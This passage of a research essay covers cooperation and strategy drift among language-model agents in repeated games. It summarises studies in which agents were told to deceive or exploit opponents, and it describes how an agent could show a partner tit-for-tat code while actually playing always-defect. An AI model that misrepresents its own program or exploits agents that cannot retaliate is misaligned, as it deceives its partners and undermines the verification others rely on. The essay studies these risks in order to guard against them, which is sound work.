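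In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to this kind of information. They described a one-shot prisoner's dilemma to nine models and gave them a similarity score, which varied from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They collected ten answers for each decision.

Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine models always defected at a score of 0%, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its answers at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

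To model these decisions, Kundu and colleagues assume that if an agent switches to another strategy, its partner makes the same switch with probability s, the similarity. In the reference game, two cooperators earn 3 each. An agent that switches to defection expects 1 if the partner switches too and 4 otherwise, so cooperation holds if

3 ≥ s + 4(1 − s)

This requires s to be at least 1/3, the ratio of cost to benefit. A population of ALLC resists rare defectors when clustering reaches the same ratio. Clustering changes which partners an agent meets, while similarity in this model affects only what the agent expects of a partner. If the score is wrong, the agent cooperates with a defector.

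The experiments give reason to worry about wrong scores. When Kundu and colleagues named a benchmark as the source of the score, the choice of benchmark made little difference. They also tried telling the models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Of the five models in this part of the study, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised such a score as noise, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the noise as informative.

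The researchers also computed real similarity scores from the models' answers to 150 questions per benchmark. Scores based on moral dilemmas or personality questions led to mostly cooperative play and about 72% of the optimal welfare. Scores based on a hard knowledge exam led to almost universal defection because the models' answers differed widely. But when each model read another's answers and reasoning on the same exam and judged their similarity itself, it found the two much more alike, and cooperation rose.

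None of these scores came from earlier games between the agents. A score based on past play would barely distinguish neutral variants. TFT and ALLC always make the same move among cooperators, so their score would be 100%. If 1% of cooperative moves failed, the two would differ only in the 0.75% of rounds that follow a partner's failed move, and their score would still exceed 99%.

A score based on chosen situations would work better. TFT and ALLC agree in three of the five situations that a strategy with one round of memory can face, so they would score 60%. TFT and ALLD would score 40%. That is above the threshold of 1/3, so an agent that treated the score as the chance of a shared decision would cooperate with ALLD.

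Similarity is also the wrong measure for an operator who wants to preserve retaliation. Two ALLC agents are 100% similar, so a population in which every agent has lost the ability to retaliate looks perfectly uniform.

### Comparing automata exactly

If an agent's strategy is a short program, an operator can compare it with another program directly. For finite automata, a standard method from computer science always gives the right answer. It reduces each automaton to its smallest equivalent form by merging states that behave alike:

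1. Put states that make the same move into one group.
2. Split a group if the same move by the partner leads some of its states to one group and others to a different one.
3. Repeat until no group splits, then replace each group with a single state. Discard any states that no sequence of moves can reach.

Two automata play the same strategy if and only if their smallest forms are identical, apart from the names of the states.

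ALLC can be written with an unnecessary second state. Like TFT, this version enters state A after the partner cooperates and state B after the partner defects, but it cooperates in both. A and B start in the same group, and every move leads back to that group, so the method merges them. In TFT, A cooperates and B defects, so they start in separate groups and the method can't merge them. TFT keeps two states and ALLC is reduced to one, which proves that the strategies differ, even if every recorded match consists of mutual cooperation.

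The comparison can also produce a test that reveals the difference. If two automata with m and n states differ, some sequence of at most m + n − 2 moves by a partner makes them respond differently. A single defection is enough to distinguish TFT from ALLC.

Access to an agent's states helps most when its trigger is long. A tester may need about a million trials to find a 20-move trigger by playing, but an agent with that trigger has only 21 states. To compare this automaton with ALLC, a computer follows 44 arrows in each round of splitting and needs about 20 rounds, so it finishes in fewer than 1,000 steps.

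An operator can also check exactly whether one automaton is a neutral variant of another. Two automata with m and n states can be in at most m × n combinations of states, so their match must start repeating within that many rounds. If both cooperate up to that point, they will cooperate forever. The states they never enter contain their off-path responses, which the operator can read one by one.

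### Programs that condition on each other's code

Agents that can read each other's programs don't need an operator to make the comparison. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the other player's code as input and then chooses a move. Moshe Tennenholtz gave the standard analysis of such games in 2004. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can gain by replacing its own program.

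The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the partner's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Under the reference game's payoffs, two copies earn 3 each, even in a single round. A partner with any other code earns at most 1.

This program is evolutionarily stable, which no strategy in the ordinary repeated game can be. If an agent drops the check and always cooperates, its code no longer matches the residents' code, so they defect against it. It earns 0 and therefore can't spread by drift. The theorem about indirect invasion doesn't apply, because it covers strategies that respond only to moves.

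However, the program also treats harmless changes as hostile. If an operator fixes a bug or adds a comment in one agent, all the others defect against it. A group of updated agents does better than the rest only once it makes up more than half of the population. Readable code doesn't ensure a good outcome either. Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman (2010) showed in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk* that when players observe each other's strategies with certainty, an equilibrium can support any feasible outcome, including mutual defection, that gives each player at least what it could secure alone.

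A more tolerant program would cooperate with any partner whose code behaves the same way as its own, however the code is written. No program can do this correctly in every case. To see why, suppose that in round t an agent runs some program M for t steps, then defects if M has finished and cooperates otherwise. The agent always makes its move in a finite time. It behaves exactly like ALLC if M runs forever, but starts defecting if M ever finishes. A general method for deciding whether two programs behave the same way would therefore also decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

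This result rules out a method that works for all programs, but people can still settle many particular cases. An agent can cooperate only if it finds a proof that its partner will cooperate, and defect if the search fails. Limiting the programs' memory also helps, because it turns them into finite automata, which can in principle be compared exactly. But one kilobyte of memory allows 2⁸¹⁹² states, so in practice the programs must be very small.

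Readable code can also help exploiters. Suppose an agent defects against any partner whose code never retaliates and plays TFT with everyone else. If a share x of the population plays ALLC and the rest play TFT, this agent earns 3 + x while it is rare. It therefore does better than the residents whenever any ALLC is present, whereas ALLD does so only when the share of ALLC exceeds 5/9. But the agent earns only 3 once ALLC is gone, and it cooperates with TFT and with its own kind. Like the predatory version of Prober, it gives TFT an advantage over ALLC, which works against the drift that ALLD depends on.

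### Language models in open-source games

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can use readable code in this way. They first showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers replaced the strategies' names and 84% when they scrambled all the names in the code.

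These are good results for models available in 2025, but the task doesn't require a model to detect hidden variants. TFT and ALLC both cooperate for ten rounds with a cooperator, so the correct answer is the same for both. A test for hidden variants would have to cover what a program does after a defection.

In the second part of the study, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each pair went through ten stages, and in each stage both agents wrote a program and the programs played ten rounds. From the second stage on, an agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

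The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not earn substantially more than them. All types generally did best when paired with the cooperative type. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time because agents found that variants of tit-for-tat were hard to beat. Programs that analysed the opponent's code during play were most common in the first stage. After that, agents relied more on the history of moves. Although they could read each other's code, they moved towards the kind of strategy that allows hidden variants to drift.

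Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then entered the average payoffs into the replicator equation to see which types would survive. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable, so the result depended on the starting shares. They also used the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coins. In the basic version, a player gains 1 for any coin it takes and loses 2 when the opponent takes a coin of the player's colour. In this game, the agents that only maximised their payoff completely replaced both other types from every starting point.

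The replicator equation has no drift or mutation. The three types represent instructions, not particular programs, so a cooperative type that is stable in this analysis could still contain both programs that retaliate and programs that don't. The study also used one model, ten runs per pairing and matches of fixed length, so it provides little evidence of how often cooperation would survive in a larger and more varied population.

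### From short programs to neural networks

Anyone with the file of a language model's weights can inspect every number, but the numbers don't list the model's responses the way an automaton's states do. A model that reads up to 1,000 tokens (pieces of text) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can receive 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different inputs of that length alone. The model is a finite machine, but it has too many states for any computer to merge them one by one.

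Two agents with the same weights, prompt, tools, memory and settings have the same strategy, and a short digital fingerprint of all these files is enough to confirm the match. Kundu and colleagues point out that such exact copies are rare in practice. If the fingerprints differ, the strategies may be the same or different. Reordering a network's internal units changes the file without changing any response, while one sentence in a prompt can turn a cooperator into a defector.

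An operator can avoid part of the problem by having the language model write a short program and letting only that program choose the moves. The exact methods then apply to the program, as long as someone repeats the comparison whenever the model rewrites it.

All of this assumes that the program an agent shows is the one that chooses its moves. In the experiments this was true because the researchers ran the submitted code themselves. When agents belong to different companies, one could show its partner the code for TFT but run ALLD, much as an imitator gives the secret handshake and then defects. A neutral host could prevent this by running both programs. Alternatively, secure hardware can sign a statement identifying the software it has loaded, or an agent can supply a cryptographic proof that a particular program produced its move. The proof must also cover the prompt, the tools and any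 software that could alter the move before it is sent.

Heller and Mohlin's one-shot model gives a way to estimate how strong such proof has to be. More sophisticated agents can sometimes deceive others about their intentions, but sophistication lowers their payoff. An efficient outcome such as mutual cooperation is stable only if the gain from defecting is smaller than this loss divided by the probability that the deception works. In the reference game, the gain is 4 − 3 = 1. If the loss is 0.2 and deception works half the time, the ratio is 0.4 and cooperation fails. If proof of the running program reduces that probability to 5%, the ratio rises to 4 and cooperation can last.

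Such proof shows which program is running but not how it would respond to a defection. The operator can read a short automaton's response from its code. For a language model, the proof would confirm that the copy tested in the laboratory has the same weights and prompt as the agent in use, but any trigger the tests missed would remain hidden.

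## What experiments with populations of language-model agents show

Researchers have begun running selection experiments in which language models supply the strategies and a computer simulates how successful ones spread. Some of these populations end up cooperating, while in others cooperation collapses. What agents copy from one another determines whether a hidden variant such as ALLC (always cooperate) could have spread through these populations by random drift.

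### Strategies written in advance

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, introduced a protocol that later studies have reused:

1. A language model writes strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in plain English. The prompt asks for one of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative or neutral), and the model writes 25 strategies for each.
2. A language model translates every strategy into a Python program.
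3. Twelve agents, each with one attitude, play matches of 1,000 rounds against each other. Before each match, an agent draws one of the 25 programs for its attitude at random.
4. A Moran process copies agents in proportion to their total payoff, without mutation, until all 12 have the same attitude.

The "neutral" attitude means only that the prompt asked for a neutral strategy, and is unrelated to neutral variants. The payoffs are those of the reference game, except that T = 5.

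Willis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three styles of prompt. One described the game directly, another also had the model criticise and rewrite its own strategy, and a third disguised the game as a situation such as a trade negotiation. They ran each condition 100 times.

Each attitude started with four agents, so an attitude with no advantage would take over in a third of runs. Under the direct prompt, the aggressive attitude took over in 14% of runs for ChatGPT-4o and 4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It did much better when it started with eight of the 12 agents, taking over in 66% of ChatGPT-4o's runs, almost exactly its starting share. Aggressive programs earned 1.81 per round against each other, while cooperative programs earned 1.55 against aggressive ones.

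In further runs, each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite, and the aggressive attitude usually won more often. Willis and colleagues suggest that this noise can hide aggression, because a partner can't be sure a defection was deliberate.

Neither step of an indirect invasion can happen in this design. Agents redraw their program before every match, so the mix of programs within an attitude never changes, and a program that never retaliates cannot become more common. Willis and colleagues chose this rule so that selection among programs would not affect the results. The design also has no mutation, so aggressive agents cannot return once they have died out.

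The published cooperation rates still give a rough idea of how forgiving the programs were. TFT, which forgives no defections, cooperates in at most one round more than its partner does. When ChatGPT-4o's cooperative programs met its aggressive ones, the cooperative programs cooperated in 37% of rounds and the aggressive ones in 26%, so on balance the cooperative programs forgave about 15% of defections. With T = 5 and such long matches, constant defection scores higher than mutual cooperation only against partners that forgive more than half of defections. These populations started well below that level and stayed there because their sets of programs were fixed.

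### Newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied the protocol to newer models from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.6), Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and OpenAI (GPT-5.4 Mini), with 500 runs per condition. When the attitudes began equally common and there was no noise, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. The count was nine in an earlier version of the paper, because two sets of strategies for Gemini 3.1 Pro were incomplete.

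The count of ten is weaker evidence than it seems, because cooperative and neutral agents usually play alike. If they earn the same, chance decides which of them wins, and each should win half of the runs that the aggressive attitude loses. This happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the direct prompt, where each won 49% of runs. Only three of the 12 combinations show the cooperative attitude leading the neutral one by clearly more than chance would produce.

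The failure of aggression is the firmer result. The aggressive attitude won between 2% and 27% of runs, less than its starting share of a third in every combination. Even when it started with two thirds of the agents, it won at most 65%. Noise made aggression more successful, and with an aggressive majority at the start, it won between 52% and 77% of noisy runs.

*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, August 2026) reported results for four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. In the May study, each company's own model translated its strategies into code, so the results could partly reflect programming skill. This time GPT-5.4 Mini translated all the strategies.

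The cooperative attitude was the most frequent winner in six of 12 combinations. Zúñiga Bolívar then had DeepSeek V4 retranslate eight of the 75 strategies, and the count rose to nine. Every change of winner was between the cooperative and neutral attitudes, while the aggressive attitude's share of runs moved by at most four percentage points. A count that changes this much with the translator cannot support a comparison between Chinese and Western models, and Zúñiga Bolívar does not claim that the Chinese models cooperate less.

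Differences between individual companies were more robust. With the direct prompt and equal starting shares, aggression won 9% of runs for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 8% for GLM-5.1, but 1% for Qwen3-Max and 2% for Kimi K2.5.

Qwen3-Max's results also show that a tournament can fail to distinguish strategy variants. Under the direct prompt, its aggressive programs never cooperated, and its cooperative programs cooperated with them in an average of one round out of 1,000. A single ALLC program among the 25 cooperative programs would have raised that average to at least 4%, so there were none. But TFT and grim trigger, which defects permanently after an opponent's first defection, both cooperate once with an opponent that never cooperates and then defect in every later round. The 25 programs could contain any mixture of these two strategies without affecting the scores.

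Rankings of companies by how cooperative their models are may not last. In a 2024 experiment cited in Zúñiga Bolívar's May paper, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language models play a donation game with reputations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first, Gemini 1.5 Flash second and GPT-4o last. In the May results, OpenAI's model was the most cooperative of the four.

### Hundreds of agents

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, moved from pairs to groups. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and three games that last 20 rounds:

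- In the public goods game, each agent keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally.
- In the collective risk game, each agent keeps or contributes one unit, and everyone receives two if at least half of the group contributes.
- In the common pool game, agents harvest a shared resource that recovers only if enough of them show restraint.

For each game, every model wrote 512 programs with a "collective" attitude and 512 with a "selfish" one. The programs receive the number of other agents that cooperated in each round, but not their identities.

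Willis and colleagues then measured what they call behavioural fingerprints. They ran each program through every history that three opponents could produce in a seven-round game. Zero to three opponents can cooperate in each round, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4,096 = 5,461 histories. They repeated each history 30 times, because some programs randomise, and recorded how often the program cooperated.

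Only seven of the 5,461 histories occur if everyone always cooperates, so a fingerprint consists almost entirely of off-path responses. Comparing fingerprints could therefore identify neutral variants, which are programs that cooperate identically on-path and differ elsewhere. Willis and colleagues used fingerprints to measure how varied the programs were and how far the two attitudes differed, but they did not look for neutral variants. A search for them should give less weight to the seventh round, because it accounts for three quarters of the histories and selfish programs almost always defect in it.

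The fingerprints help explain the results under selection. In the public goods game, the collective programs of Claude and GPT came closest to a lenient rule, which cooperates if at least one of three opponents did so in the last round. Gemini's came closest to a strict rule, which requires all three to have cooperated. Four agents that always contribute earn 40 units each over 20 rounds. An agent that never contributes would earn 50 against three partners with the lenient rule, but only 21.5 against three with the strict one. Defectors can therefore invade a population with the lenient rule without any drift.

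To simulate selection, Willis and colleagues created 512 users, each with one model and one attitude. In every generation, the users' agents played in random groups of four or 64. Each user then compared payoffs with another user and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if that user had earned more. A user's attitude and model also each had a 0.25% chance of changing at random. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, with welfare on a scale from the lowest possible total payoff (0%) to the highest (100%).

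| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In the collective-risk game, the worst outcome is to fall one contributor short, so a group of 64 in which nobody contributes scores 24%. The 23% result is therefore not evidence that some cooperation survived.

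An attitude also predicts behaviour imperfectly. When Willis and colleagues made selection four times as strong, the share of collective users in the common pool game with groups of four fell from 56% to 12%, yet welfare rose to 94%. Gemini's selfish programs had taken over, and they managed the resource well in small groups.

Random changes give about one user per generation a new attitude, so selfish agents keep entering the population. But hidden variants cannot drift in this design either, because a user who copies another's model and attitude draws a new program from the set of 512 instead of copying the other's program. A program that doesn't retaliate is therefore never copied.

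### Why the results differ

In the experiments with pairs, aggression usually failed, while selfish users dominated the groups of 64. The studies differ in many ways at once:

| | Experiments with pairs | Experiments with groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opponents per game | 1 | 3 or 63 |
| Rounds | 1,000 | 20 |
| Information | the opponent's moves | number of cooperators |
| Population | 12 | 512 |
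| Selection | Moran process | imitation of successful users |
| Mutation | none | 0.25% per trait |
| Attitudes | aggressive, cooperative, neutral | collective, selfish |
| End of a run | one attitude remains | 2,000 generations |

The choice of models is unlikely to be the main reason the two kinds of experiment gave different results, because GPT-5.4 Mini took part in both. In pairs, its aggressive programs won 2% to 12% of runs that began with equal shares. In groups of 64, its selfish programs ended up with 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game.

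Group size has a large effect by itself, since the groups of four and 64 used the same programs and the same imitation rule. A contributor to the public good gets back half of its unit in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64. Retaliation is also less targeted in the larger group, because an agent that stops contributing harms 62 bystanders along with the offender. Multiplying contributions by 32 in groups of 64 would keep the contributor's return at one half and isolate the effect of less targeted retaliation.

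Small groups also let cooperators benefit from each other. If half of all users are collective, a collective agent in a group of four has a one in eight chance of having only collective partners. In a group of 64, that practically never happens.

The strategy set and the stopping rule both favour cooperation in the experiments with pairs. Two of the three attitudes cooperate with each other, so two thirds of a balanced population starts out cooperative, and a run ends as soon as one attitude has won. In the experiments with groups, selfish newcomers kept entering the population for 2,000 generations. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the selection rule or the scale explains the contrast between the two sets of experiments. Answering that would require varying the two separately in the same game.

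### Repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of making cooperation worthwhile. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 2. They told every model to maximise its own points.

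- With repetition, the same agents meet again with probability 0.8 after each round.
- With reputation, agents change partners every round and see a new partner's recent record. In an extended version, they also see the records of that partner's past partners.
- With mediation, agents can let a mediator choose their move. The mediator's full plan is public, and its choice can depend on who else has delegated.
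- With contracts, agents agree on payments that depend on their moves.

For mediation and contracts, each agent proposes a plan and the agents vote on which to use. The scores below are averages over the four games, on a scale where universal defection is 0 and universal cooperation is 1. Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection by starting with equal shares of the six models and applying the replicator equation for 1,000 steps. They could not do this for reputation, because an agent's payoff there depends on a changing series of partners.

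| Mechanism | Score with equal shares | Score after selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | not available |
| Extended reputation | 0.23 | not available |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition did almost as well as the other two mechanisms after selection, but it depends on agents being ready to retaliate against defection. In this prisoner's dilemma, defectors can invade once the share of agents that cooperate unconditionally exceeds 1 − 1/(0.8 × 2), or 37.5%. The score of 0.99 doesn't show how close the final populations were to this threshold, because agents that lost their readiness to retaliate would score the same as long as everyone cooperated.

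Reputation also depends on off-path retaliation, because agents must withhold cooperation from partners with bad records. Tewolde and colleagues call agents that always cooperate "second-order free riders" because they leave punishment to others. But a loss of retaliation does not explain why reputation scored poorly, since the models defected against 80% to 100% of partners that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet.

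Under mediation, the mediator retaliates according to its plan, so the agents don't have to. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate to it, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. If its partner delegates, an agent earns 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing. This holds even if neither agent would ever retaliate by itself, so losing the ability to retaliate does no harm.

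A lenient mediator that always cooperates for its clients would give the same result as long as everyone delegates, so agents' preferences between the two mediators could drift. But the lenient mediator's plan would be public, and any capable agent could immediately exploit it by refusing to delegate and defecting. The lenient mediator therefore could not spread unnoticed for long among agents that look for such opportunities.

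Contracts can remove the need for retaliation. If a defector has to pay its partner more than 1, cooperating earns more in this prisoner's dilemma whatever the partner does. With a payment of 1.5, an agent that defects against a cooperator ends up with 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating. Nobody pays when everyone cooperates, so the penalty is off-path, as retaliation is, but selection among the agents cannot remove it because whoever enforces the contract maintains it.

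Contracts also create new ways to gain at a partner's expense. In a population with equal shares of the six models, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have scored if every agent had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. Unlike repetition, mediators and contracts require someone whom all agents trust to carry them out. None of the four mechanisms guarantees cooperation, because universal defection remains an equilibrium under each.

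The simulated selection in *CoopEval* includes no drift and acts on six fixed models whose responses to defection never change. The high scores after selection show that models that cooperate under these mechanisms outcompete those that don't, but the scores provide no evidence about whether retaliation would last once everyone cooperates.

### Whether agents follow evolutionary predictions

In all these experiments, the researchers programmed the selection, so the results show what would happen if users copied success in the assumed way, but not whether they do. A separate question is whether language models respond to a game's incentives as the theory assumes.

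Han and colleagues tested how scaling payoffs affects cooperation. Under the replicator equation, multiplying all payoffs by the same number should not change cooperation, because it only changes how fast the population moves along the same path. Yet every model's cooperation rate changed, often in opposite directions for different models, so the average across models does not describe any individual model.

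In a finite population with fitness exp(βπ), however, multiplying payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, which weakens drift relative to selection. That could change how strategies spread, but it gives an agent no reason to play differently within a match.

In the same study, an agent's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's. This finding matters more for indirect invasion, because such agents may keep cooperating partly because they cooperated in the previous round. If so, the calculations for TFT would overestimate how reliably they retaliate.

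Tewolde and colleagues varied the continuation probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and their results only partly matched theory. Cooperation under repetition hardly changed in the prisoner's dilemma, which is compatible with theory because tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation in this game at any value above 0.5. Under reputation, however, cooperation was higher when further rounds were less likely, even though a shorter future should make a good reputation less valuable.

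Having models write their strategies as code in advance avoids part of this problem, because the moves no longer depend on how a model reads a number in a prompt. Such programs are better suited to testing evolutionary theory, while live agents give more direct evidence about deployment, so an experiment on hidden variants should include both.

### A direct test of indirect invasion

The studies described here leave out at least one of the necessary ingredients, usually the copying of an exact strategy. An experiment that includes them all could use the reference game with fitness equal to exp(payoff) and proceed as follows:

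1. Prepare agents that play TFT, contrite TFT and ALLC, both as programs and as live language models with written instructions. Check that they all cooperate with each other, then stage defections to confirm that only ALLC fails to retaliate.
2. Fill a population with TFT or contrite TFT and replace 10% of the agents with ALLC. Copy each parent's complete strategy to its offspring, including the prompt.
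3. Run populations of 100 and 1,000 agents, with no mistakes and with 1% of cooperative moves failing. Record how often ALLC reaches the invasion threshold of 5/9 before it dies out.
4. Turn 2% of the agents into ALLD when ALLC has reached 50%, 70% or 90% of the population, and follow what happens.

Theory makes distinct predictions for the third step:

| Resident | Failed moves | Chance that ALLC reaches 5/9, 100 agents | Chance that ALLC reaches 5/9, 1,000 agents |
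| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TFT or contrite TFT | none | 18% | 18% |
| TFT | 1% | 31% | 97% |
| Contrite TFT | 1% | 15% | 2% |

Mistakes help ALLC against TFT and hurt it against contrite TFT, and both effects are much stronger in the larger population. With 500 runs per condition, researchers could easily tell most of these predictions apart, but not 15% from 18%, so the smaller population alone would be a poor test of whether contrite TFT protects cooperation.

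In the fourth step, if ALLC is at 50% in a population of 1,000, defectors should decline. At 70%, they should spread at first and then disappear as ALLC becomes scarce. At 90%, they should usually take over.

The experiment also needs a control in which the drifting variant is harmless. Contrite TFT can serve as that variant in a TFT population where agents make no mistakes. It drifts just as ALLC does, but it still retaliates, so defectors should fail whatever its share of the population. If defectors also invaded the control populations, lost retaliation could not be the explanation.

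Live agents are more expensive than programs, but not prohibitively so. If 100 agents each play one match per generation, a run of 35 generations requires about 14,000 decisions. At the price Han and colleagues paid per decision, each run would cost about $9, and 500 runs would cost less than $5,000. Payoffs from a single match are noisy, so detecting small effects of selection among live agents would probably require more matches per generation.

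The experiment would also measure mutation, for which theory provides no numbers. Researchers could ask a language model to shorten, update or rewrite a TFT agent's instructions thousands of times, and fingerprint each result. A seven-round game with one opponent has only 127 possible histories, seven of which arise under full cooperation. The fingerprints would show how often a rewrite keeps those seven responses intact but removes retaliation. If this happened to one agent in 1,000 per generation, drift would reach the danger point about once every 560 generations. The population would get there sooner if rewrites removed retaliation much more often than they restored it.
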